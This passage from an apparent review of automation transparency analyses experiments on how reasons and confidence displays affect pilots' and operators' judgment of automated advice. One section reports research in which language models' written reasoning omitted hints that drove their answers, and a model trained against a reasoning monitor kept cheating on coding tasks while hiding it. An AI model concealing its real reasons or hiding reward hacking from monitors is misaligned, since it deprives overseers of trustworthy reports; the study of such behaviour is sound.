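People also vary in how much information they can take in. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that a more transparent display helped people use automation more accurately only if they scored higher on a measure of attentional ability. More information can also do harm. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department of the early experiments, found that displays giving reasons generally improved performance, but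 some that added further detail made it worse.

This spread matters more to a designer than the average. If true effects follow a bell curve with the invented figures above (an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5), about 27% of transparent displays would make performance worse.

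## Explaining the system's reasons: better judgment or more agreement

A stated reason can help a pilot tell good recommendations from bad ones, which raises d′, or it can make the pilot more likely to accept both kinds, which only makes c more negative. An experiment can separate these effects only if some of its recommendations are wrong, because otherwise every extra acceptance looks like an improvement. The main experiment with airline pilots included no wrong recommendations.

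### Twelve airline pilots and a diversion planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays for a NASA program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. NASA was developing the planner for future airliners that would carry fewer crew and get help from someone on the ground in emergencies. The planner examines runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft. It estimates each one's risk from factors such as weather, terrain, crosswind, runway length and the number of people living under the approach path, then recommends the runway with the lowest risk.

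Twelve airline pilots played the ground operator, and all but one of them had more than 10,000 hours of flight experience. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to find landing sites for six aircraft in each, which makes 432 decisions in total. Every pilot used each of these displays in two scenarios:

- **Baseline** showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
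- **Value** added the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. Failure here meant a missed approach, not a crash.
- **Logic** added sentences explaining which conditions en route, on the approach and at landing had led to that figure.

With all three displays, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation and ask the planner about other airports. The best available option had an 80–100% chance of success for half the aircraft (low risk) and a 40–65% chance for the other half (high risk).

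In a questionnaire after using each display, pilots rated their trust in the planner highest when it gave reasons and lowest at baseline. They also checked its recommendations less when the display showed the probability, opening the weather or the charts for the recommended airport 28–44% of the time, compared with 62–65% at baseline. Adding the reasons made little further difference to how often they checked.

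| | Baseline | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked into other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked into other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

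One clear benefit of showing the probability was that pilots divided their limited time among six aircraft more sensibly. At baseline, they spent as much effort on safe diversions as on risky ones. Once they could see the probability, they looked for alternatives about half as often when the risk was low and as often as before when it was high.

The effect of the reasons is harder to determine. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested improving the planner with a decision model that was effectively the one it already used. At least this pilot had not learned much from the explanations.

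Sadler and colleagues say in their abstract that agreement with the planner increased with transparency, but their statistical test found no significant effect. Agreement was high throughout (73–95%), which left little room for an increase. They also contradict themselves about risk, reporting in the results section that pilots agreed more when risk was high and in the discussion that they agreed less. The counts in the table fit the discussion. Reasons may also have made pilots pickier about poor options, since the same table shows that only two pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they had reasons, compared with six when they had the probability alone. This is weak evidence, because there were only twelve pilots and no test of that difference.

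A bigger limitation is that every recommendation was the best one available according to the planner's own algorithm. The experiment could therefore measure something like a hit rate but not a correct rejection rate, and it could not detect overtrust. Pilots who checked less missed no bad recommendations because there were none. If the planner had used outdated weather for 100 recommendations, and pilots had checked these as often as they checked the ones in the experiment, they would have opened the weather or the charts for more than 60 of them with the baseline display, but for fewer than 45 with either of the other displays.

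The airport that is "best according to the algorithm" is not necessarily the best choice. Pilots said that in a real emergency they care whether the airport has services for their airline, but Sadler and colleagues do not list this among the planner's main factors. A pilot who rejected a recommendation for that reason would have counted as disagreeing with it, though perhaps with good cause.

### Uncrewed vehicles and advice that is sometimes wrong

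Experiments on managing several uncrewed vehicles usually include wrong advice. Typically, software recommends one plan and offers a second as a backup, and the participant chooses between them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, by Mercado and colleagues, gave each participant three displays that successively added the levels of the SAT model. With more transparency, people accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the incorrect ones, as one would expect if the added information improved judgment.

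In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers and colleagues had people defend a base using a mixed team of vehicles. According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the study found more correct responses, as Mercado's similar study had. But the displays differed in whether they added predictions and uncertainty to the reasons, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the reasons themselves. In related work, *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) found that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that performance improved when information about uncertainty was added, even though people seemed to find the interface less usable. This suggests that popularity is a poor basis for choosing displays.

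Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, who helped develop the SAT model, also co-authored Mercado's paper. That is no reason to dismiss its results, but it makes experiments by other groups more valuable. Those experiments have had mixed results. *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2021), by Bhaskara and colleagues, reports favourable ones. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, more transparency made people's decisions about a program's proposals more accurate.

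Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether the effect of transparency depends on how reliable the system is. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each made 120 choices between two vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and the weights given to these factors varied between choices. Hazards such as thunderstorms could affect any of the three factors. A program called the Recommender calculated which vehicle was better and proposed it, but it sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. It was fully accurate on 65% of the choices for half the participants and on 90% for the other half.

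Both displays in this experiment gave some reasons. The less transparent one showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, along with its final scores. The more transparent one also showed how the Recommender had reached those scores. It placed a symbol above the bar for every hazard the Recommender had counted and printed the amount added or subtracted. If the Recommender failed to count a thunderstorm, the storm appeared on the map but not above the bar, so the participant could see the mistake by comparing the two.

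The fuller display raised the average hit rate from 88% to 94%. Most of the benefit went to people with the less reliable Recommender, who rejected more of its good advice without the fuller display. Their average decision time also fell from 18 seconds to 13.5, and they reported slightly less workload. They made better use of the system, though their trust in it did not change.

There was no such improvement for wrong advice. People using the 90% reliable Recommender rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations with the simpler display and 65% with the fuller one. They still accepted about a third of the bad advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. People using the 65% reliable version with the fuller display rejected 76%, which suggests that they looked at the same information more carefully when they expected errors. That comparison is shaky because the more reliable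 Recommender made at most 12 errors per person, some of which didn't affect its recommendation, and the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant.

The study also used an unusual definition of a hit, which required a participant to accept the right plan and correctly say whether the information behind it was accurate. Some of the Recommender's mistakes did not change which vehicle was better, so a participant could score a hit by noticing an error and accepting the plan anyway. Part of the increase in hits may come from spotting errors, which makes the result a little less one-sided than it looks. This doesn't change the result for the dangerous cases, where the error made the recommendation wrong.

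In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft and colleagues varied the stakes instead of the automation's reliability. Participants could win or lose more money on some decisions than on others. They could also pay to use a calculator to check the advice. When the stakes were high, people checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. More transparency reduced checking without improving accuracy. It also removed the extra time that people otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions.

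Loft and colleagues regard the time saved as a benefit. It could also mean that people skipped a second look when it was most worthwhile, although accuracy did not suffer measurably. Knowing that a mistake would have serious consequences did more to make people reject bad advice than seeing more of the system's workings did. Not all later results agree. In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues reported a gain in accuracy in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

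### RoboLeader: when reasons helped and when they stopped helping

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that reasons can improve judgment. It reports two experiments with RoboLeader, a program that proposes detours for a military convoy. In each experiment, 60 participants supervised three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. RoboLeader made 18 proposals to each participant, 12 right and 6 wrong.

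A map showed possible hazards on the planned route, such as dense fog or an obstacle. Messages from the commander told participants whether a hazard was real or had already cleared. Participants who kept up with the messages could make every decision correctly without RoboLeader's help, but their other tasks made keeping up difficult.

One group saw only the proposal, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both, plus how long ago RoboLeader had received the information (for example, one, four or six hours). In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer because they covered every hazard and the weight given to each.

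| | Experiment 1: no reason | Experiment 1: reason | Experiment 1: reason and age | Experiment 2: no reason | Experiment 2: reason | Experiment 2: reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct proposals refused (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.36 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
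| Response bias, c | −0.79 | −0.23 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Trust (scale of 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages in the first two rows, but they make the first experiment easier to interpret. When the system gave reasons, people accepted about a fifth of the wrong proposals, compared with more than half without reasons, and they still accepted almost as many good ones. Sensitivity rose a great deal, and the bias towards acceptance mostly disappeared. If the reasons had only made people more suspicious, they would have rejected many more of the good proposals.

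The group that made the best decisions reported the lowest trust on the questionnaire, although only the difference from the third group was statistically significant. A team choosing a display by its trust scores would have ranked the most successful one last.

Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because they had told participants what the age meant but not how to use it. If a report of fog is four hours old, the fog may or may not have lifted, and a busy person who can't decide may defer to RoboLeader. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test it directly, for example by giving another group a rule for using the age.

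The finding suggests a problem with the survey aircraft's display, which shows the line "Wind data is 50 minutes old". An operator who doesn't know how much the wind can change in 50 minutes may not benefit from reading it. A more useful line would connect the age to a consequence: "Wind data is 50 minutes old. If fuel use is a tenth higher than planned, the aircraft lands with 14%, below the minimum." This version takes longer to read, but the operator doesn't have to work out what the age implies.

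In the second experiment, giving reasons did not significantly change how many wrong proposals people accepted. Wright and colleagues note that even the group without reasons accepted far fewer than its counterpart in the first experiment (1.00 compared with 3.25). They take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency. But people in the second experiment also refused about four times as many correct proposals. In the groups without reasons, sensitivity was almost the same in both experiments, while bias shifted from accepting to refusing. The extra hazards on the map seem to have made people warier of detours without making them better at judging which ones to take. Comparing separate experiments is somewhat risky, though, and the second task was probably harder.

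### How a reason changes a decision

People may take any explanation as a sign that a planner is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Pilots would then accept both good and bad advice more readily. Gegoff and colleagues mention earlier research in which transparency made people's use of automation less accurate by biasing them towards agreement, and this tendency could be the cause. It could also have contributed to the pilots' higher trust in NASA's planner, although that planner never failed them, so their trust may have been justified.

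People may also skim. They see reasons on the screen, assume that those reasons would reveal any problem, and stop consulting other sources. The drop in checking in Loft's experiment and the large share of visible errors that Gegoff's participants missed both fit this explanation. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people had ignored the information or looked at it without understanding it. To find out, they suggest tracking eye movements or covering the information so that people have to uncover it.

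Finally, a reason can expose the error. In RoboLeader's first experiment, the program gave its reason for a detour and the commander's messages reported whether the hazard was still there. A participant who read both could see the contradiction. Without the reason, the participant first had to work out which hazard had prompted the detour.

These effects can all occur at once in the same person using the same display. An experiment could separate them by giving some participants empty reasons, such as "This route best meets the mission's requirements", which would be equally true of any recommendation. If acceptance rose as much with empty reasons as with real ones, the content of the reasons could not be responsible for the increase. The experiments by Sadler, Wright and Gegoff did not include such a group, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect came from the content.

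### What a reason must contain to expose an error

Reasons can be tested like any other displayed item, by asking whether they would look different if the advice were wrong. The table shows this test for three possible errors in a hypothetical diversion planner.

| Error | A reason that hides it | A reason that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner used an old weather report. | "Weather is suitable." | "Visibility 5 km, from the 13:00 report." |
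| The runway closed this morning. | "Runway is long enough." | "Runway 27 listed as open in notices up to 06:00." |
| The planner had no crosswind data. | "Lowest risk of all airports in reach." | "Crosswind: not included." |

The reasons in the middle column summarise conclusions that the planner drew from the faulty input, so they sound as good as they would if the input were correct. The reasons in the right column give the input itself, specifically enough for a pilot to check it against another source. A pilot who has just heard on the radio that visibility is down to 800 metres would see at once that "5 km" is wrong, whereas "suitable" would still be open to debate.

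A pilot without an independent source can't make that comparison, but can still use the stated source and time to judge where to look and how much may have changed. As RoboLeader's third display shows, a time alone may not be enough.

Explanations need to make missing factors visible, because they ordinarily list only what the system took into account, and people rarely notice what isn't on a list. Gegoff's display used the same hazard symbols on the map and above the bars, so that a symbol missing from one could stand out against the other. An aircraft planner could keep a fixed row for each important factor and leave it blank when the data are absent. Gegoff's participants still missed many errors, so showing the gap is necessary but evidently not enough.

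The system should also show how much a reason matters to its recommendation. Suppose the planner recommends one airport over another because of visibility, and the two would be equally good if visibility at the first fell to 2 km. If the planner displays "Best choice while visibility stays above 2 km", the pilot knows that a report of 1 km would change the recommendation and a report of 4 km would not. Without that threshold, a pilot who finds a small discrepancy has to either ignore it or redo the whole comparison, which the pilots in Sadler's study, with six aircraft to land, would hardly have had time to do.

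### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

The explanations discussed so far came from the calculation that produced the advice. This is why people in Gegoff's experiment could catch the Recommender's mistakes. If it added 10 minutes for a storm when it should have added 14, the display showed the 10. A separate program that wrote explanations from the correct data would have shown 14, so the explanation would have looked right even though the recommendation was wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Pilots need faithful explanations because, when the calculation is faulty, the explanation includes the fault.

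A conventional planner's explanations can be faithful because programmers can print the values the software used. They can still mislead by omission. NASA's planner uses more than ten factors, and a display with room for three might leave out the one that decided between two similar airports. But the complete record exists, so the designer can test whether the displayed factors would have been enough to produce the same choice.

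A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches how the model reached the answer. For example, a model that recommends an airport "because of the shorter flight time" may have picked it because it came first in the list.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether the reasoning that two models write out before answering includes what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation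 was not evidence of an honest one.

These were exam questions with planted hints, and newer models may do better or worse, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a model would misstate its reasons for a diversion. But they show that fluent, relevant reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, and a pilot reading it would have no way of noticing.

Written reasoning can still be informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. OpenAI then trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Training a model's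 explanations until operators like them carries a similar risk, because it rewards explanations that look good whether or not they are true.

In a broader set of tests, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning generally worked better than watching only its actions and final answers, and that models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a monitor looks for any trace of misbehaviour in a long text and can succeed even when the text leaves a lot out. An operator has a few seconds to read perhaps two sentences, which need to include the factor that mattered. Good results for monitoring are therefore weak support for showing a model's reasoning to a pilot as an explanation.

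Where possible, a designer should have conventional software calculate and show the figures, and use the language model only to put them into words. A program can then check every number in the text against the software's record. If the model itself makes the recommendation, the display can at least show the weather reports and notices it retrieved, with their times. The pilot can verify these whatever the model's actual reasons were.

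Developers can also test a model's stated reasons before anyone relies on them. Suppose a model recommends airport B over airport A "because of better weather". The developer gives both airports identical weather, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If it still recommends B, something other than weather was at least part of the reason. Because these models can give different answers to the same question, the developer has to repeat the comparison many times and across many diversions. If the model passes, its stated reasons usually match its choices in situations like the ones tested. The pilot still can't be sure that this holds for the recommendation on the screen, which is a good reason to display the weather report next to the model's assessment of it.

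## Showing how sure the system is

A pilot who has no time to check the planner's reasons would still like to know how likely the recommendation is to be right. An interface can show three kinds of information that bear on this, and they are easy to confuse:

- **Overall reliability** is the share of the system's past recommendations that were right, for example 75%. The figure is the same on every flight.
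- **Input uncertainty** is doubt about the facts the system worked from. The wind data may be 50 minutes old, or nobody may know how much fog will slow a vehicle down.
- **Confidence** is the system's estimate that this particular recommendation is right, for example 60% for the airport it has just proposed.

Overall reliability can't help a pilot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, because the figure is the same for both. Input uncertainty shows the pilot something to check, but not whether it matters. Old wind data, for example, is harmless if the nearest airport is ten minutes away and the tanks are half full. A confidence figure accounts for this but doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A figure of 60% could mean that the weather report is unreliable, or only that two airports are almost equally good, in which case picking the wrong one would do little harm.

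### When a confidence figure is calibrated

A confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% are right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated assistants. The calibrated one draws a confidence figure between 50% and 95% at random, then gives the right answer with that probability. The overconfident one draws its figure the same way but gives the right answer with a lower probability, which the program picks between 50% and the displayed figure, favouring values close to the displayed figure. Its answers marked 90% are right about 77% of the time.

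The developer of a real system can't set these probabilities and has to measure them. The usual method is to group past recommendations by the confidence shown and compare each group's figure with the share that were right. The expected calibration error sums up the differences:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all recommendations) × |confidence shown − share that were right|

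Suppose a planner gave 100 recommendations a confidence of 90%, and 82 were right. It gave another 100 a confidence of 60%, and 58 were right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.05. Most of it comes from the 90% group, where pilots are least likely to check. The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 recommendations that are truly 90% reliable, chance typically shifts the share that are right by about 3 percentage points, so 82 is probably a real shortfall. With 20 recommendations, chance shifts the share by about 7 points and could easily explain a similar shortfall. Developers may never collect enough cases of a rare emergency to check the confidence figure a crew would see in one.

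As with trust, being calibrated on average isn't enough. If a planner shows 75% confidence every time and is right 75% of the time, its expected calibration error is zero, but operators learn nothing from the display beyond the planner's overall reliability.

A confidence figure that was calibrated in testing can become inaccurate in service even if nobody changes the software. Suppose recommendations marked 90% are right 92% of the time in clear air and 72% of the time in icing, and nine out of ten test flights were in clear air. The average is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 72, or 90%, so the figure passes the calibration test. On a winter route where half the flights meet ice, recommendations marked 90% are right only 82% of the time. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each condition the pilot may meet, and the interface should probably withhold the figure in untested conditions.

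Showing confidence needs particular care in systems built on neural networks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people and AI answering questions together, cites a 2017 finding that modern networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

### Can people learn to correct a biased figure?

If a planner's confidence figures are always somewhat too high, pilots might learn to adjust for this. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this idea with 200 people online. Participants watched moving dots of two colours, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They had to judge whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants were told after every judgment whether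 theirs was correct.

Li and Steyvers gave one group confidence figures that matched the AI's accuracy. A second group got overconfident figures, where about 75% meant the AI had an even chance of being right, and a third got underconfident ones. Over 50 trials, accuracy in these three groups rose from 55–62% to 86–88%. A fourth group got reversed figures, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. That group's accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

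Li and Steyvers describe how a person converts the displayed figure into a belief with an equation in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is the person's general readiness to trust the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. In the model, each surprise shifts both numbers a little. Before people had any experience with the system, the estimated averages were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with those values would read 90% confidence as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. People therefore tended to trust low-confidence answers too much at first.

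This is encouraging for systems with a steady bias, but the conditions were favorable. The figures were so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, and feedback came immediately. In contrast, a crew that diverts to one airport seldom finds out whether another would have been better. A learned correction also goes out of date when a software update removes the bias, and pilots who kept discounting the figures would then refuse good advice.

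### Pilots, ice and low-confidence advice

The main evidence that confidence displays help pilots is twenty years old. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and respond to ice, which can disturb the airflow enough to make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

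The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also less prone to automation bias, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). Fewer stalls among experienced pilots is stronger evidence than most transparency experiments offer, since many of them have students choose between buttons.

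A common strategy among these pilots, however, was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right. This made some sense, because the system was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, compared with 89% when it was high. Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice would have avoided three wrong recommendations for every right one they lost. The display worked partly because low confidence meant the advice was probably wrong, and few developers would sell a system that was wrong so often when it was unsure.

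### Labels that meant 60% and 90%

Tatasciore and colleagues used the vehicle-choice task from Gegoff's study, with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Even its low-confidence advice was more likely right than wrong. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, 100 with a simpler display and 100 with a fuller one that showed how the Recommender had calculated its scores. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission and received feedback after each.

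For 67 of the students, every recommendation also had a label, either "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". They had learned in training that these meant 60% and 90%, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 students saw no labels.

| | No labels, simpler display | No labels, fuller display | Labels, simpler display | Labels, fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
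| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Response bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |

(A summary table in the paper gives the average hit rates for the two displays the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

The fuller display improved people's sensitivity but also made them more willing to accept advice, so nearly all of the benefit came from accepting correct advice more often. Under the bell-curve assumptions, if the bias of the students without labels had stayed at −0.23, their gain in sensitivity would have raised their correct rejection rate by about 6 points.

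The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, or on workload, trust or usability, but people did respond to them. When the Recommender was "highly confident", they accepted 91% of its correct advice and refused 64% of its wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", the figures were 87% and 74%, and they took about 12 seconds to decide instead of 10. Sensitivity was about the same under both labels, but bias was −0.53 under "highly confident" and −0.23 under "somewhat confident". Since both labels appeared equally often, their opposite effects roughly cancelled out.

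It is sensible to lean towards accepting advice that is 90% likely to be right, although this means missing more of the rare errors. In each block of 100 missions, only 5 wrong recommendations were labelled "highly confident", and people accepted about 2 of them. They accepted about 5 of the 20 wrong ones labelled "somewhat confident", so most of the errors they accepted came with a warning. The 64% estimate is also uncertain, because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with the higher label.

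Tatasciore and colleagues expected people who saw the lower label to consult the detailed reasons, which would have made the two features more useful together, but they found no sign of this. With the lower label, people refused 75% of wrong advice when they had the fuller display and 74% when they had the simpler one. This may be because the experimenters assigned the labels at random within the fixed proportions, so a label had no connection to the particular storm or fog bank that the Recommender had missed. Students who saw "somewhat confident" knew that an error was more likely but not where to look for it.

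### What acting on the labels is worth

In each block of 100 missions, 50 recommendations were marked "highly confident", of which 45 were right and 5 wrong. The other 50 were marked "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right and 20 wrong. The table uses these counts to compare a few simple policies. Its last column adds 10 for each wrong recommendation accepted and 1 for each correct one refused.

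| Policy | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice refused | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| Refuse everything "somewhat confident" | 65 | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| Refuse everything | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| What the students with labels did | 85 | 7 | 8 | 78 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the icing pilots' rule of refusing low-confidence advice gives 65 right decisions here, compared with 75 for accepting everything. The threshold for accepting advice is then 50%, and both labels are above it. In the icing experiment, the threshold fell between the two settings of 25% and 89%, so pilots could use the display to judge when to change their decision. This may explain much of the difference between the two results. Tatasciore and colleagues also point to this explanation, though the experiments also differed in the participants, the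 task and the type of display.

With the 10-to-1 weighting, a recommendation needs about a 91% chance of being right to justify accepting it, so even "highly confident" is not enough. Of the 50 recommendations with that label, 45 are right and 5 are wrong. Accepting them all gives a penalty of 5 × 10 = 50, and refusing them all gives 45. Refusing is better whenever the ratio is above 9 to 1. A designer who knows that a wrong landing site is far worse than a needless delay shouldn't put a reassuring label on a 90% chance.

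The students made the right decision 85% of the time, but under the 10-to-1 weighting they would have done slightly worse than if they had refused every recommendation and taken the backup plan. They had no reason to be that cautious, since the experiment didn't penalise wrong acceptances more heavily than wrong refusals.

Pilots can often check advice as well as accept or refuse it, and confidence labels may be most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose an operator has time to check 50 of the 100 recommendations, and checking a wrong one always reveals the error. Checking 50 at random would catch 12 or 13 of the 25 errors on average, while checking all the "somewhat confident" ones would catch 20 and miss the other 5. Real checks are less dependable, and the students missed about a quarter of the errors that carried the lower label.

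### Percentages, categories, graded alarms and ranges

Tatasciore and colleagues chose two categories because categories take less effort to read than numbers, but people may not know what a category means. A pilot could easily take "somewhat confident" to mean 75% or 40%. The students knew that it meant 60% only because they had learned it in training.

More precise formats have not worked better. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two papers by Bartlett and McCarley (2017 and 2019) in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, but none of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

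A likelihood ratio is also easy to misread. A ratio of 39:1 in favour of orange means that the evidence is 39 times as likely if the image is mostly orange as if it is mostly blue. If mostly orange and mostly blue images are equally common, the chance that the image is mostly orange is 39/40, or 97.5%. If only one image in 40 is mostly orange, the same ratio gives a chance of 50%. A percentage that takes the base rate into account saves the operator this calculation.

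Spain and Bliss combined a percentage with a coloured bar in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009). Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether they contained an enemy target. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%, and these figures were accurate. With the clearer images, the students reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time, respectively. Spain and Bliss take this as a sign that people adjusted their compliance to the system's confidence.

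However, if the aid is right about 75% of the time and the image adds little, a person should report a target nearly every time instead of matching their answers to the percentage. Based on the reported averages, the students were right on about 70% of the clearer images marked 75%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the aid. Spain and Bliss also worry that people reported more targets that weren't there as the aid's stated confidence rose. On clearer images without a target, students reported one 63% of the time when the aid showed 75%, compared with 36% without an aid. A rational observer would accept some of that increase when targets are common.

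Graded alarms have a better record. An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high", and a graded one adds a step between them, such as "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues cite two 2014 studies by Wiczorek and co-workers that found benefits over two-state alarms. Participants in those studies had a second task at the same time, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check rely more on the grade to decide which alarms deserve attention. That would also fit the icing pilots, who had an aircraft to fly. Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment had no second task, so it couldn't test the idea.

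When the system predicts a quantity, a range is a natural way to show how sure it is. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work from 2021 in which people made better decisions when they saw a range beside the estimate than when they saw the estimate alone. Suppose the survey aircraft's planner predicts landing with 18% fuel and gives a range of 14% to 22%, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. The operator can see that the range extends below the 15% minimum. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of landing below the minimum is about 11%, and the display could show that figure directly. Developers can check these ranges much as they check percentages, by counting how often the actual fuel level fell inside them.

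### Uncertainty in language models' answers

A language model asked about a diversion might write a paragraph with a dozen claims, one of them wrong. The pilot can't identify the wrong claim from a single confidence figure for the whole paragraph. Developers estimate a model's uncertainty mainly by looking at the probability it gave each word it wrote, asking it to state its confidence, or generating several answers and checking whether they agree.

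Word probabilities are easy to obtain, but they measure how likely a model is to use a particular word, which is slightly different from how likely it is to be right. If a model is equally likely to begin a recommendation with "Divert" or "Land", each word may have a probability of about 50%, even if the model would name the same airport either way. An interface that coloured the word red for its low probability would only be showing uncertainty about phrasing.

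Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much detail an interface should give about uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one number for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a number for each step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

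| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading individual words was meant to signal doubt, but it made people agree with the model significantly more often overall (73% compared with 67%). Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, which looks mostly like a shift in bias toward agreeing. Confidence figures for the whole answer or for each step didn't raise agreement, but they made people less sure of their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

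The effect on checking depended on the display. People who saw a figure for each step followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, so the figures seem to have helped them skip some unnecessary searches, though the overall drop in checking could also be a sign of complacency. With one figure for the whole answer, people also reported searching more often when the model was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%), and checking did not fall significantly overall. On this evidence, the single figure is the safest of the three displays for a designer who wants to prompt checking, though its group also had the lowest accuracy, by a margin that may be due to chance.

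The experiment can't show the effect of detail alone, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and where their figures came from. The word shading used word probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own statements of confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the figures realistic, so the model was often confident when it was wrong. More accurate confidence figures might have led to better decisions.

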